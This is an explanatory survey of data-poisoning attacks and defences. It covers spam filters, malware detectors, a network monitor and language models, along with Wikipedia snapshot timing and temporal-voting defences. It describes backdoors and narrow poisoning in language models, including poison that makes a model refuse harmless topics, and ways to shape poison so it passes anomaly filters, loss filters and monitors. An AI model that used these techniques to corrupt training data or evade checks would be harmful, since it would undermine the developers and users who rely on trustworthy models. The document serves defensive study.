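Testing by source beat RONI except when few devices were compromised, when it did worse than no defence. It removes a group if the model does even slightly better without it, with no margin for chance, so it was probably discarding honest devices in those cases. When each device sent 100 readings, neither method helped once half the devices were compromised.

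The trusted set did not need to be large for these simple problems. In one experiment with 1,000 training points, the method needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than using no defence, and came close to perfect removal with 280.

Baracaldo and colleagues also designed a version for developers who have no trusted data. It splits every source's data between training and testing, and when it evaluates a source, it removes that source's data from both sets. In a small simulation, removing the poison only from the training data lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because predictions that matched the poison still counted as correct in the test. Removing it from both sets raised accuracy to 93%.

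All of this depends on trusted provenance, a record of each item's origin that contributors cannot forge. An attacker who could forge it might send poisoned data under an honest device's name and get that device's data thrown out. Baracaldo and colleagues assume these records are cryptographically protected, but they also accept simpler evidence, such as which account posted a tweet. That record is still correct even if an attacker hijacks the account.

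Fake accounts are a harder problem because they let one attacker split the poisoned data into many small groups, each with little effect. The researchers left collusion between sources for future work. A developer could group accounts by sign-up date, network or similar voting behaviour, as in the clustering of hijacked mail accounts, but rejecting a group would also exclude data from any honest users in it. Every attack in these experiments aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the results do not show that grouping would catch a focused attack.

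### Poison designed to pass the test

An attacker can run the same check as the defender. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes a targeted attack called StingRay that works this way. To get a malicious phone app past a malware detector, StingRay starts with harmless apps that resemble the target and adds a few of the target's features to each, such as a request for access to the user's contacts. The altered apps are still harmless, so the developer correctly labels them that way. StingRay then measures how much each one damages a copy of the detector and discards any that damage it too much. The rest have little effect individually but together make the detector accept the malicious app.

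Suciu and colleagues compared RONI with a version that is given the attacker's target input and measures each item's effect on that input alone. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the system.

| System | Average poisoned items per attack | Attack success rate | Attacks fixed by RONI | Attacks fixed by the target-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 16 | 70% | Too costly to run | Too costly to run |
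| Android malware detector | 77 | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Predictor of software exploits | 7 | 6% | 0% | 40% |
| Predictor of data breaches | 18 | 34% | Ran out of time | 20% |

RONI fixed none of the attacks in the two systems where it ran. For the image classifier, it would have required training more than 50,000 models for each threshold tested. The comparison puts RONI at a slight disadvantage, because this version had no clean held-back set to test on.

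Knowing the target helped less than one might expect, and on the exploit predictor the cleaned model kept only 67% of its original performance. This is because both versions judge items one at a time. Testing a candidate model trained on the whole batch avoids that weakness. If the test set includes the malicious app, or something close enough to it, a successful attack shows up as a wrong answer. The test can stop the release, but it doesn't identify the items responsible.

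### Narrow poisoning in language models

Narrow poisoning can leave a language model's benchmark scores almost unchanged, as it did for Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 honest examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught a model to insert a chosen word or kind of word, such as "Guatemala" or a year, into its answers on one task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attack needed no trigger beyond the task itself.

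With the most effective form of poison for each model, the attack success rate exceeded 70% in 11 of the 12 models. The chosen content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks on average, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point. These results come from LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers updated all the weights, the attack success rate averaged 4.7%, compared with 43.1% with LoRA, so the choice of training method can matter more than the test.

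*Winter Soldier* (2025) similarly found no significant difference on seven benchmarks between clean models and models with a secret response planted during pretraining. Scores also stayed stable in an experiment with poisoned votes on chatbot answers.

Adding poem-writing to the benchmark would not be enough, because a poem that mentions Guatemala isn't wrong. The developer has to compare the new model's answers with the old model's. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, do this in two stages. Both models first read the same text, and the method compares the probabilities they give to each possible next word. If *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities and *m* is their average, the difference is:

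*D* = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, so *D* is zero when the models agree exactly. Averaging *D* over each task's prompts shows on which tasks retraining changed the model most. Training on clean data changes models too, so the second stage searches the three most changed tasks for words or phrases that recur in the new model's answers but never appear in the old model's. It raises an alarm if any of them appears in at least 60% of the new answers.

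The researchers tested the method on 216 poisoned models and found that it detected strong attacks more reliably than weak ones, with few false alarms on clean models. It needs no correct answers, so testing a wide range of prompts is practical; theirs covered 141 tasks. But the attack's target must be among those tasks, just as RONI needed the targeted email to be in its test set. An attack that affects only half the answers would also fall below the alarm threshold, and poison that varies its wording should be harder to catch than a fixed phrase.

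Reading the new data can suggest what to test. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI agent on eight harmful and five harmless cases of fine-tuning. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected 19.4% of the harmful cases when it had only a fixed safety benchmark, and 56.2% when it had the training data, the original and fine-tuned models, and tools for designing its own tests. Audits of the finished model also caught some of the poison in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, where data filters had failed, but the audits worked less well when the behaviour needed a trigger.

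### Building a replay set

A replay set is the trusted data used in a holdout replay. Its labels should come from sources that attackers cannot influence, such as trained staff or, for spam, a poll of randomly chosen users. A random slice of the incoming data is risky because it may contain the same poison as the training batch.

The held-back set needs both ordinary cases and cases that someone would have a reason to attack. A mail provider might include bids, invoices, password resets and bank alerts, while a malware team might include families it has missed before. If the company expects bids next month, staff can write some realistic ones now. New data can also suggest cases to add. For example, a sudden run of spam naming one small company is a good reason to test legitimate mail about that company.

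Developers should look at the results for each group of cases as well as the average. In a set like the one in *Localize-and-Detect*, which has 4,229 prompts and up to 30 per task, failing every prompt on one task would lower the average by only 0.7 points. But checking many groups produces false alarms. If each of 141 groups has a 1% chance of failing by luck, a clean model will fail one or two of them on a typical run. The developer can retest those groups on fresh examples before rejecting the batch.

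The held-back set also has to change as the data does. If all its spam is two years old, it won't show that a candidate has learned to catch this month's spam, and the candidate may even look worse. The developer can add newly labelled cases before each retraining run and retire the oldest, while keeping a fixed core for comparing models over time. The core also helps against slow poisoning. If an attacker does a little damage in each batch, every candidate may pass a comparison with last week's model, so the developer should sometimes compare new candidates with a much older model. For a product with frequent releases, such as a coding assistant, the developer can run a short set before each release and the full set less often.

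Replay items and near-copies of them must stay out of the training data, or the candidate model may memorise the answers. Keeping replay items secret makes it harder for attackers to check their poison in advance, but secrecy alone is weak protection because attackers can collect similar data. When Suciu and colleagues hid the malware detector's training data from the attacker, the StingRay attack's success rate fell from 50% to between 21% and 29%. Hiding the replay set might give similar protection, but they did not test that.

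If a candidate model fails, the safest response is to keep the old model and hold the whole batch in quarantine. The developer can then look for the cause by retraining repeatedly, leaving out a different source or group of sources each time. Splitting the batch at random works less well, because each half may still contain enough poisoned data for the attack to succeed, or too little for the failure to show.

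## A network monitor retrained every week: filtering out anomalies

A holdout replay can find a fault only after a model has trained on the data. An anomaly filter works before training and uses fewer resources, but it must first learn what normal data looks like. If it learns this from operational data, an attacker can gradually change what counts as normal.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies this problem in a monitor for an internet backbone, the high-capacity network that carries traffic between cities. The monitor looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. Every week it retrains on the previous week's measurements, leaving out any that it flagged as anomalous, so it filters its own training data.

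### How the monitor learns normal traffic

The researchers used traffic from Abilene, a backbone with 12 sites. Every five minutes the network recorded the volume of traffic on 54 links, which gave 2,016 sets of measurements a week.

Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, for example between day and night. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns that account for most of this variation, and on Abilene four were enough. The monitor splits each new set of measurements, *y*, into a part that the patterns can reproduce and a remainder:

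*y* = *y*(normal) + *y*(remainder)

It raises an alarm if the squared size of the remainder exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a network has only two links, which always carry equal traffic. If the first link reads 300 and the second reads 100, the closest point that fits this normal pattern is 200 on each. The remainder is +100 and −100, with a squared size of 20,000, so the monitor raises an alarm. Then suppose an attacker spends a week making traffic on the first link rise and fall independently of the second. PCA finds the directions in which the data varies most, so the learned pattern tilts towards the first link. The same reading then leaves a smaller remainder and may not raise an alarm.

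### A sudden attack and a slow one

In the experiments, the attacker controls one entry point to the network, for example through a hijacked router. Before the flood, he sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the route he plans to use. He cannot remove other people's traffic or falsify the measurements.

The most practical version adds chaff only when the entry link is already busy. If *y* is the link's current traffic, *a* is its average and *θ* sets the strength of the attack, the amount added is:

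chaff = (max(0, *y* − *a*))^*θ*

This makes the peaks higher and leaves the quiet periods unchanged, which increases the variation that PCA measures. The attacker only needs to know the traffic on his own link. For comparison, the researchers also simulated an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere.

| Poisoning | Time taken | Extra traffic on the attacked links | Floods that escape detection |
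|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.67% |
| Sudden, local knowledge | 1 week | 10% | 28% |
| Sudden, full knowledge | 1 week | 10% | 38% |
| Sudden | 1 week | About 18% | 50% |
| Gradual | 3 weeks | Growing 5% a week | 50% |
| Gradual | 3 weeks | Growing 15% a week | Over 70% |

The figures vary slightly between the group's publications. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) gives 24% for a sudden attack with 10% extra traffic, and reports that using more principal components did not help.

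An attacker with a 28% chance of escaping detection can try again five minutes later. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would escape 63% of the time, although the failed ones would alert the network's operators.

In the gradual version, called the Boiling Frog attack, the attacker adds so little chaff in the first week that the monitor accepts most of it as normal. The retrained monitor accepts slightly more, so the attacker adds slightly more the next week. When traffic grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the monitor rejected only about 5% of the chaff throughout. At 15% a week it rejected more at first, but after a month of retraining on the chaff it had accepted, its rejection rate fell to about the same level.

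If the growth compounds, the attack at 5% a week leaves the attacked links carrying about 16% more traffic by the third week. That is close to the 18% that the sudden attack needs, so by then the slower attack saves little traffic. It mainly helps the attacker because no single week stands out from the one before.

The researchers ran the gradual attacks on simulated traffic because Abilene's real traffic changed too much over six months for the monitor to work consistently from week to week. They regarded stable traffic as the easy case, so the monitor's failure there is strong evidence against it. The exact number of weeks is less certain, since on a real network the attacker's changes would mix with ordinary ones.

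### Medians instead of averages

The researchers' defence, also called ANTIDOTE, changes how the monitor measures variation. PCA uses the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can greatly increase. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

MAD = 1.486 × median of |*x* − median(*x*)|

The constant puts MAD on the same scale as the standard deviation for normally distributed data. For the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the MAD is 1.5. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 39.6, but the MAD stays at 1.5. ANTIDOTE looks for the patterns with the largest MAD and also uses medians to set the alarm threshold.

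Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE and the original monitor had similar numbers of missed attacks and false alarms. Under poisoning, ANTIDOTE missed substantially fewer floods and rejected more of the chaff, and its advantage grew as the attacker added more chaff. This held for nearly all routes through the network. In one example with 35% poisoning, the original monitor's main pattern turned sharply towards the attacked route, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less.

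Medians protect the monitor only while most of the data is legitimate. They may also slow its response to legitimate changes in traffic. If a university starts sending large backups every Friday, a method that gives little weight to unusual values may keep treating the backups as anomalies.

### The limits of slow poisoning

The effect of slow poisoning is easier to calculate for a simpler detector. Suppose the detector stores the average of its training data as a centre, accepts any new item within a distance *r* of it, and then updates the centre with the accepted items. The attacker's best move is to place each item at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction he wants the centre to move.

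If the detector keeps all its old data, it becomes harder and harder to move. Starting with *n* honest items, an attacker who supplies the next *k* moves the centre by about:

*r* × ln(1 + *k*/*n*)

With 1,000 honest items, moving the centre by one radius takes about 1,700 poisoned items, and moving it by five radii takes about 147,000. There is no limit to how far the centre can move, but the number of poisoned items needed rises steeply with distance.

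A detector that must track changing data usually discards old items. Suppose it stores *n* items and each new one replaces an old one at random. An attacker who supplies all the new items then moves the centre by an average of *r*/*n* per item. With *n* = 1,000, moving it five radii now takes only 5,000 items, because the attacker's items gradually replace the honest data that held the centre in place.

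The movement has a limit if honest users keep contributing. Let *ν* be the attacker's share of new items, and *d* the distance the centre has already moved. Honest items still cluster around the original centre, so they pull it back. The average change per item is:

[*νr* − (1 − *ν*)*d*] / *n*

The two pulls balance when the change is zero, which gives the furthest the centre will move on average:

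*d* = *νr* / (1 − *ν*)

| Attacker's share of new items | Furthest average movement, in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |

Suppose an attacker supplies 10% of the data for a detector that stores 1,000 items, and wants it to accept a malicious item 1.1 radii from the original centre. He must move the centre by 0.1 radii, which takes about 2,560 new items, of which about 256 are his. If the malicious item were 1.2 radii away, he could not, on average, move the centre far enough however long he continued, though random variation might occasionally carry it a little further. An attacker who supplied all the new data could move the centre 0.1 radii with 100 items.

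This limit depends on honest data still entering the training set. Once the centre has moved far enough, the detector may start rejecting honest items on the far side, which weakens the pull back towards the original centre. A sudden rise in the false rejection rate is therefore a good reason to stop retraining. The limit also depends on the attacker's share of the data staying small, and without a contribution cap he can increase that share by sending more items.

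The limit doesn't apply to the backbone monitor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes attackers who insert a few items of their own from those who slightly alter many existing ones. The backbone attacker is in the second group. He can add chaff to any of the week's measurements of his route, so there may be no unaltered measurements to offset the chaff's effect on the learned pattern.

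### Poison that looks ordinary

Gradual change is only one way past an anomaly filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poison that passes in a single batch. They tested five kinds of filter, which removed items that:

- lay far from the average of their class, such as spam or legitimate mail;
- lay far from that average along the line joining the two classes;
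- did not fit the main patterns in the data, much as in the backbone monitor;
- had a high loss, meaning that a model trained on all the data predicted their labels badly;
- lay far from their nearest neighbours.

All the existing attacks tested against these filters failed, because the attacks' designers had not planned for a defence. The new attacks succeeded with 3% poisoned data, raising the error rate of a simple classifier from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails, a standard collection for testing spam filters, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

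Two ideas made this possible. The first was to put the poisoned items close together. A nearest-neighbour filter would normally flag an item far from all honest data, but not if several other poisoned items are beside it. For the classifiers in the study, an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned items, repeated many times. A duplicate check would catch exact copies but might miss copies with small changes.

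The second idea was to search for the most damaging items that the filter's rules still allow. The attacker works out how far an item may lie from the class average, then searches within that distance. To get past a loss filter, he first chooses the faulty model he wants the developer to end up with. He then picks items that this model predicts well, so that the poison has a low loss once training has gone wrong.

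The simulated attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and most real attackers would know less. Even so, the results show that a filter's success against older attacks proves little.

The filters in this study also learned what was normal from a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Comparing new items only with trusted data should prevent poisoned items from clustering to make each other look normal to a nearest-neighbour filter, but an attacker could still look for harmful items within the accepted range.

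### Loss and perplexity in language models

A loss filter for language models relies on poisoned examples being harder to learn than clean ones. The developer trains the model briefly on all the data, discards the examples the model still predicts badly, and trains again on the rest.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested anomaly filtering on an attack that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group. They trained Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about what random removal would achieve. About 52 poisoned examples remained among 5,000, so the filter discarded half the clean data and slightly raised the poisoning rate, from 1% to 1.04%.

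The researchers suspect that the poison was easy to learn because the model already knew how to refuse. Safety training had taught it to turn down harmful requests, and the poison only extended this to new subjects. The remaining examples might still be enough for a narrow attack. In other runs on two newer Llama models, poisoning 0.2% of the data produced refusal rates of 73% and 76% when the attack covered one topic in one context, such as a political party's healthcare policy. (The attacker in most of the study publishes a poisoned add-on for a model, so the filter test was a side experiment.)

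Perplexity filters look for text that a language model finds hard to predict. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gives each one a probability *p*, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Strings of unrelated words have much higher perplexity than ordinary sentences.

The poison in *Winter Soldier* was of this kind. An optimisation program had chosen its tokens for their effect on training, which produced mostly a jumble of words. A standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality, and *Winter Soldier* concludes that a perplexity filter would also remove the poison easily. It reports an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison but gives no figure for honest text. Ordinary prose could score 8.6 on the usual scale, so the figure may be a logarithm. The paper also does not measure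 how much honest data either filter would reject.

These filters are therefore useful against gibberish, and they require little enough computation to run on all the data. They offer little protection against fluent text that trains a model to do something familiar in the wrong context. They could also reject legitimate but unusual data, such as computer code, dialect or the jailbreaks that users report.

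Newer filters track how a model learns each example. Security Boulevard's *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (2026) describes one called TellTale, presented by its developers at a security conference in 2025. It follows each example through training and analyses its path as a spectrum of frequencies, which reveals differences between poisoned and clean examples. TellTale needs no trusted data, and its developers report that it works on images, audio and text. That would help a developer with no clean baseline, but it requires training a model on the suspect data first. Some poison may still get through, since the poison in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) survived every data filter its designers tried.

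### False alarms at Meta

People may switch off a filter that is wrong too often. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened at Meta, where engineers retrain many models every few hours or days. The engineers were looking for bugs rather than attacks. For example, if a faulty release of the Facebook app breaks the sound, data about which videos people listen to will be wrong, and so will any model trained on it.

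Meta's earlier tool checked each feature (a kind of input to a model) and alerted an engineer when the share of records with a value for that feature dropped by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced them. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the tool.

The number of features explains much of the problem. Suppose a model has 20,000 features and an alarm goes off whenever one is more than three standard deviations from its average. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 54 features will trigger the alarm on a day when nothing is wrong.

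Comparing each day only with the day before causes more false alarms, because people use Instagram differently on Sundays and Mondays. Meta's new system, GATE, compares each day separately with many earlier days. It also groups features that usually change together and looks at the average change in each group, so one odd feature is less likely to set off an alarm.

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two sets of Instagram data, each covering about a month. They measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct, with the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of the days that harmed a model. GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of an earlier method on one set and 1.3 times on the other, an average of 2.1 times.

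False alarms could still have been frequent despite these ratios. In the first set, 17% to 33% of days were bad, depending on how much harm was needed to count a day as bad, so an alarm that went off every day would have had the same precision. Each set also had only about 30 days, so a few unusual days could change the results considerably.

If the system blocks retraining too often, the model in use becomes outdated, and if it blocks too rarely, users get a broken one. Meta also tests each retrained model on held-out data, but that data comes from the same days as the training data and probably contains the same bugs, so a faulty model can pass.

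### Choosing what to compare a batch with

GATE compares each feature with its average over the past seven days. This is sensible at Meta, where some features, such as a video's total number of views, can only grow. But it could hide a Boiling Frog attack, which relies on each week's data looking normal compared with the week before. Any filter that adjusts to slow change has this weakness to some extent.

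The practical answer is to compare each batch with a fixed, trusted baseline as well as with the previous batch. The next table applies both checks to the four growth rates from the backbone experiments. Each check raises an alarm when traffic is more than 10% above the level in its comparison data. The threshold is invented, and the calculation ignores ordinary variation.

| Growth per week | Alarm against the previous week | Alarm against the fixed baseline |
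|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | Week 10 |
| 2% | Never | Week 5 |
| 5% | Never | Week 2 |
| 15% | Week 1 | Week 1 |

At 5% a week, the baseline alarm goes off a week before the original monitor could miss half the floods. The previous-week check is still useful because it shows when a sudden change began. A third comparison, with the same weekday in recent weeks, would prevent many of the false alarms caused by weekends.

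Legitimate traffic also grows, so the fixed baseline will trigger more and more alarms as it ages. Staff should investigate these alarms instead of letting the system reject the batch automatically. They can check which part of the data has changed. If traffic has grown by 10% on every route, the network is probably just busier, but if only one route has grown by 10%, staff should find out who is sending the extra traffic. Similarly, when user feedback changes, staff can check whether the change comes from the whole user base or from a small group of accounts.

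The baseline will eventually need replacing. Staff should choose and check the new data themselves, because a baseline that updates automatically from accepted batches will shift with any poisoned data in them. They should also compare the new baseline with the oldest one they have kept, just as they compare candidate models with a much older model.

Some developers use machine learning to detect changes in data, which gives attackers another model to target. Malware-detection teams use drift detectors to tell when new malicious programs no longer resemble the ones their classifier learned from. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on these detectors. A drift detector that retrains on incoming files needs its own fixed baseline.

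A baseline check is also unlikely to catch poison that stays within the normal range, such as Koh and colleagues' carefully placed emails or a few dozen fluent refusals. To guard against such poison, the developer has to test the candidate model's behavior or limit how much of the batch any one contributor can supply.

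## Wikipedia snapshots and dated headlines: waiting before inclusion

An anomaly filter checks data against what the developer knows on the day the data arrives. Waiting before adding the data to the training set allows time for later evidence, such as a user's complaint, to appear.

Researchers have used Wikipedia to measure the effect of timing. Many developers train on its articles, which are web data rather than operational data. The problem is the same, though, because anyone can add material and other people need time to check it.

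### Timing an edit to reach a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of all its articles instead of allowing crawlers to copy its live site, and people who train language models download those snapshots. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could predict when an article would be copied and make a malicious edit just before then, which they called frontrunning.

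At the time, English Wikipedia began a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs shared out the articles and copied them in order of ID number, which took nearly a day. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the start time live, and the copying speed changed little between snapshots. An attacker could therefore use a simple formula:

predicted copying time = start of the new snapshot + time the last snapshot took to reach the article

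Wikipedia published the time of every edit, but not the time it copied each article for a snapshot. If a snapshot includes an article's 13:40 edit but not its 14:20 edit, Wikipedia copied the article between those times. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range, because Wikipedia copies articles in order. Carlini and colleagues predicted most copying times for the next snapshot to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for uncertainty about the true times, they assumed that an attacker could predict them to within an hour.

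They then estimated how long a bad edit lasts. They considered it unethical to vandalise articles as a test, so they searched 18 months of edits for comments that editors typically leave when they undo something. They assumed each edit with such a comment had undone the edit immediately before it.

| Time since the edit | Share of the undone edits still in place |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | About 35% |
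| 1 hour | About 32% |
| 1 day | 10% |

The table leaves out bad edits that nobody undid, so the true survival rates are higher. It also includes honest mistakes, which editors may find faster or slower than deliberate poisoning.

An attacker has to edit just before the snapshot, so that editors have little time to respond, but not so late that the snapshot misses the edit. Carlini and colleagues accounted for both risks and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles with one attempt per article. Where the timing was uncertain, they assumed the worse case for the attacker, so the figure is a low estimate in that respect. But they expected rate limits and IP bans to keep any real attacker well below it.

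An attacker needs far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, as in Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, a 6.5% success rate means about 3,850 well-timed edits. One person would struggle to make that many in a day unnoticed, but could spread them over many accounts.

Of the 35 Wikipedias in other languages that the researchers tested, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Training sets for these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

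### Random order or a hold

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that the attacker does not know when to edit. They put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If Wikipedia spread the copying randomly over 24 hours, a bad edit that lasts 2.5 hours would usually be gone before the program reached the article:

share of articles protected = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

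Copying articles in random order leaves about 10% of them exposed. This figure is not comparable with the 6.5% estimated for the attack with no defence, because the 6.5% allows for large errors in the attacker's timing. An attacker who knew exactly when each article would be copied could get almost every edit into the snapshot, and random order hides that time. Random order helps much less if the attacker uses fake accounts to restore each edit after someone removes it.

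The second defence is to delay publishing the snapshot. Wikipedia would take the snapshot, wait a day, apply any corrections trusted editors had made in that time, and then publish it. The researchers estimate that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits removed from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot.

Two details of this design matter for any quarantine. The snapshot is frozen during the wait, since an attacker could otherwise time an edit for the end of it. Only trusted editors' corrections count, so that attackers can't use the wait to delete good text.

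Neither defence stops an attacker who chooses articles that few people read or languages with few moderators, or whose poison looks acceptable to a human editor. Carlini and colleagues point out that general web crawls are even harder to protect, since no moderator watches the whole web and a page may change completely between visits for innocent reasons.

The researchers told Wikimedia about the problem before they published, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. There is no public sign that Wikimedia adopted either defence. In January 2026 it introduced a new export process and reduced its snapshots to one a month. The staff record of the change, Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), recommends the new files because they are more stable and gives no security reason. Neither that record nor the public download page,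 Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads*, mentions a random order or a hold. Monthly snapshots give attackers half as many chances, but a bad edit that gets in stays in the latest copy for longer.

### What a hold removes

Waiting removes poison only if something exposes it in the meantime and the developer then deletes it from quarantine. On Wikipedia, an editor usually exposes it by undoing the change. For operational data, the signal might be a ban on the contributor's account, a complaint from somebody the poison harmed, or another security company identifying a file as malicious.

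Suppose people find a fraction *p* of the remaining bad items each week. After *T* weeks, the share left is (1 − *p*)^*T*. If they find half each week, a two-week hold leaves a quarter. But some poison may be of a kind that nobody looks for, and all of that survives however long the developer waits. If *u* is the share of bad items that nobody looks for, then:

share left = *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*)^*T*

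| Length of hold | Somebody looks for all of it | Nobody looks for 20% of it | Nobody looks for any of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 week | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 weeks | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| 4 weeks | 6% | 25% | 100% |
| 8 weeks | 0.4% | 20% | 100% |

In the first column, an attacker who needs 250 items to survive must send 1,000 if the hold lasts two weeks and 4,000 if it lasts four. In the second column, the attacker never needs to send more than 1,250, even if the developer waits a year.

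A constant weekly rate is also too optimistic, because people catch the obvious cases first. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) summarises a 2016 study by Kumar and colleagues of known Wikipedia hoaxes. People detected 92% of them within a day, but 1% lasted for more than a year, and the longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. The share still undetected fell from 8% after a day to 1% after a year, which means it halved about every four months on average. For hoaxes like these, people would detect most of them during the first day of a hold and few more during a second week.

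Waiting will help much operational data less than it helps Wikipedia. Millions of people read Wikipedia's articles and any of them can correct an error, whereas a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer goes into a private database. If the developer's staff don't look at the thumbs-up either, it belongs in the last column of the table.

A developer can change that by having staff check a random sample during the hold. Suppose they check 1% of all items, always recognise poison, and delete everything from the same account when they find a bad item. An account that has sent 100 bad items then has a 63% chance of losing them all, compared with 10% for an account that has sent ten. If staff ban an account for payment fraud, they can also delete its data from quarantine, even though nobody has examined that data. An attacker can limit his losses by spreading the poison over more accounts, so this works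 best alongside a contribution cap.

The waiting period should start when the developer receives each item, and contributors must not be able to set that date. If the waiting period relies on a date in an uploaded file, an attacker can make new poisoned data look a month old.

The date web text appeared can also be a warning sign. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added user comments as higher risk, though it does not report a test of this mitigation. A developer could hold only the new comments and use the rest of the page immediately.

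### Models from different months that vote

A hold keeps recent data out of training. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead lets the developer use recent data but limits how much it can affect the result. The paper assumes an attacker who can add or remove any number of training items but cannot backdate them, so every item the attacker touches must carry a date from the period when the attacker was active.

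They measure such an attack in two ways. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began. Duration is how long it lasted, from the first poisoned item to the last. With time counted in months:

earliness = last month of data collection − month of the first poisoned item + 1

duration = month of the last poisoned item − month of the first poisoned item + 1

If data collection ends in December and an attacker sends poisoned data from May to July, the attack has an earliness of eight months and a duration of three.

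Temporal aggregation is a defence in which the developer trains a new model each month on that month's data alone, and the latest *k* models vote on every input. The method also allows each model to train on several recent months. An attack that began in the last *τ* months cannot have affected models trained before then, but in the worst case it controls all *τ* models trained since.

This leads to the earliness theorem. Let *A* be the number of votes for the winning answer among the older *k* − *τ* models, and *B* the number for a rival answer among the same models. If *τ* is no larger than *k*, no attack that began in the last *τ* months can change the result as long as, for every rival:

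*A* ≥ *B* + *τ*

If the rule for breaking ties favours the rival, the winning answer needs one more vote.

In an example with 24 monthly models, an attack takes place during the last eight months. Of the 16 older models, 13 classify a message as spam and three classify it as legitimate. In the worst case, the attacker makes all eight later models classify it as legitimate.

| | Spam | Legitimate |
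|---|---|---|
| 16 models from before the attack | 13 | 3 |
| 8 later models, all controlled by the attacker | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |

The answer is still "spam", whatever data the attacker sent and however much. If the older models had split 11 to 5, the worst case would be 11 votes against 13, and the guarantee would not apply. That would not mean that an attack had succeeded or was even likely to succeed.

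With 24 models, the theorem can also never cover an attack that began more than 12 months ago, because the attacker could then control most of the votes. Even for an attack that began exactly 12 months ago, the older models would all have to agree.

A similar theorem covers duration, but it needs more agreement among the models. A three-month attack might have happened at any point in the last two years, so the answer has to hold for the worst possible timing. The amount of data each model uses also matters, because poison from a single month can reach 12 models if each trains on 12 months of data, but only one if each trains on one month.

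#### The test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost, an American news site, published over 71 months from 2012 to 2017. The task was to predict which of 41 categories each headline belonged to. They simulated monthly retraining and tested on the last 35 months, always using models trained only on earlier data.

With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the method guaranteed the right answer for a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The researchers calculated these guarantees without poisoning any data. They counted the models' votes on clean data and applied the theorems, which cover every possible attack within the time limit.

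An ordinary model trained on the latest month classified only 54.09% of the headlines correctly, so the guarantee could cover little more than half of them at best. The task is hard, with many overlapping categories, and a spam filter that is usually right should have wider voting margins.

Voting adds little computation to training, since the developer trains one new model a month and keeps the old ones. Running 24 models on each input could take a lot of computation, but Wang and Feizi's models shared one large language model that turned headlines into numbers, and differed only in a small final layer. The method suits systems that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as spam filters and malware detectors, but it is hard to see how chatbots could use it to vote on a paragraph of text.

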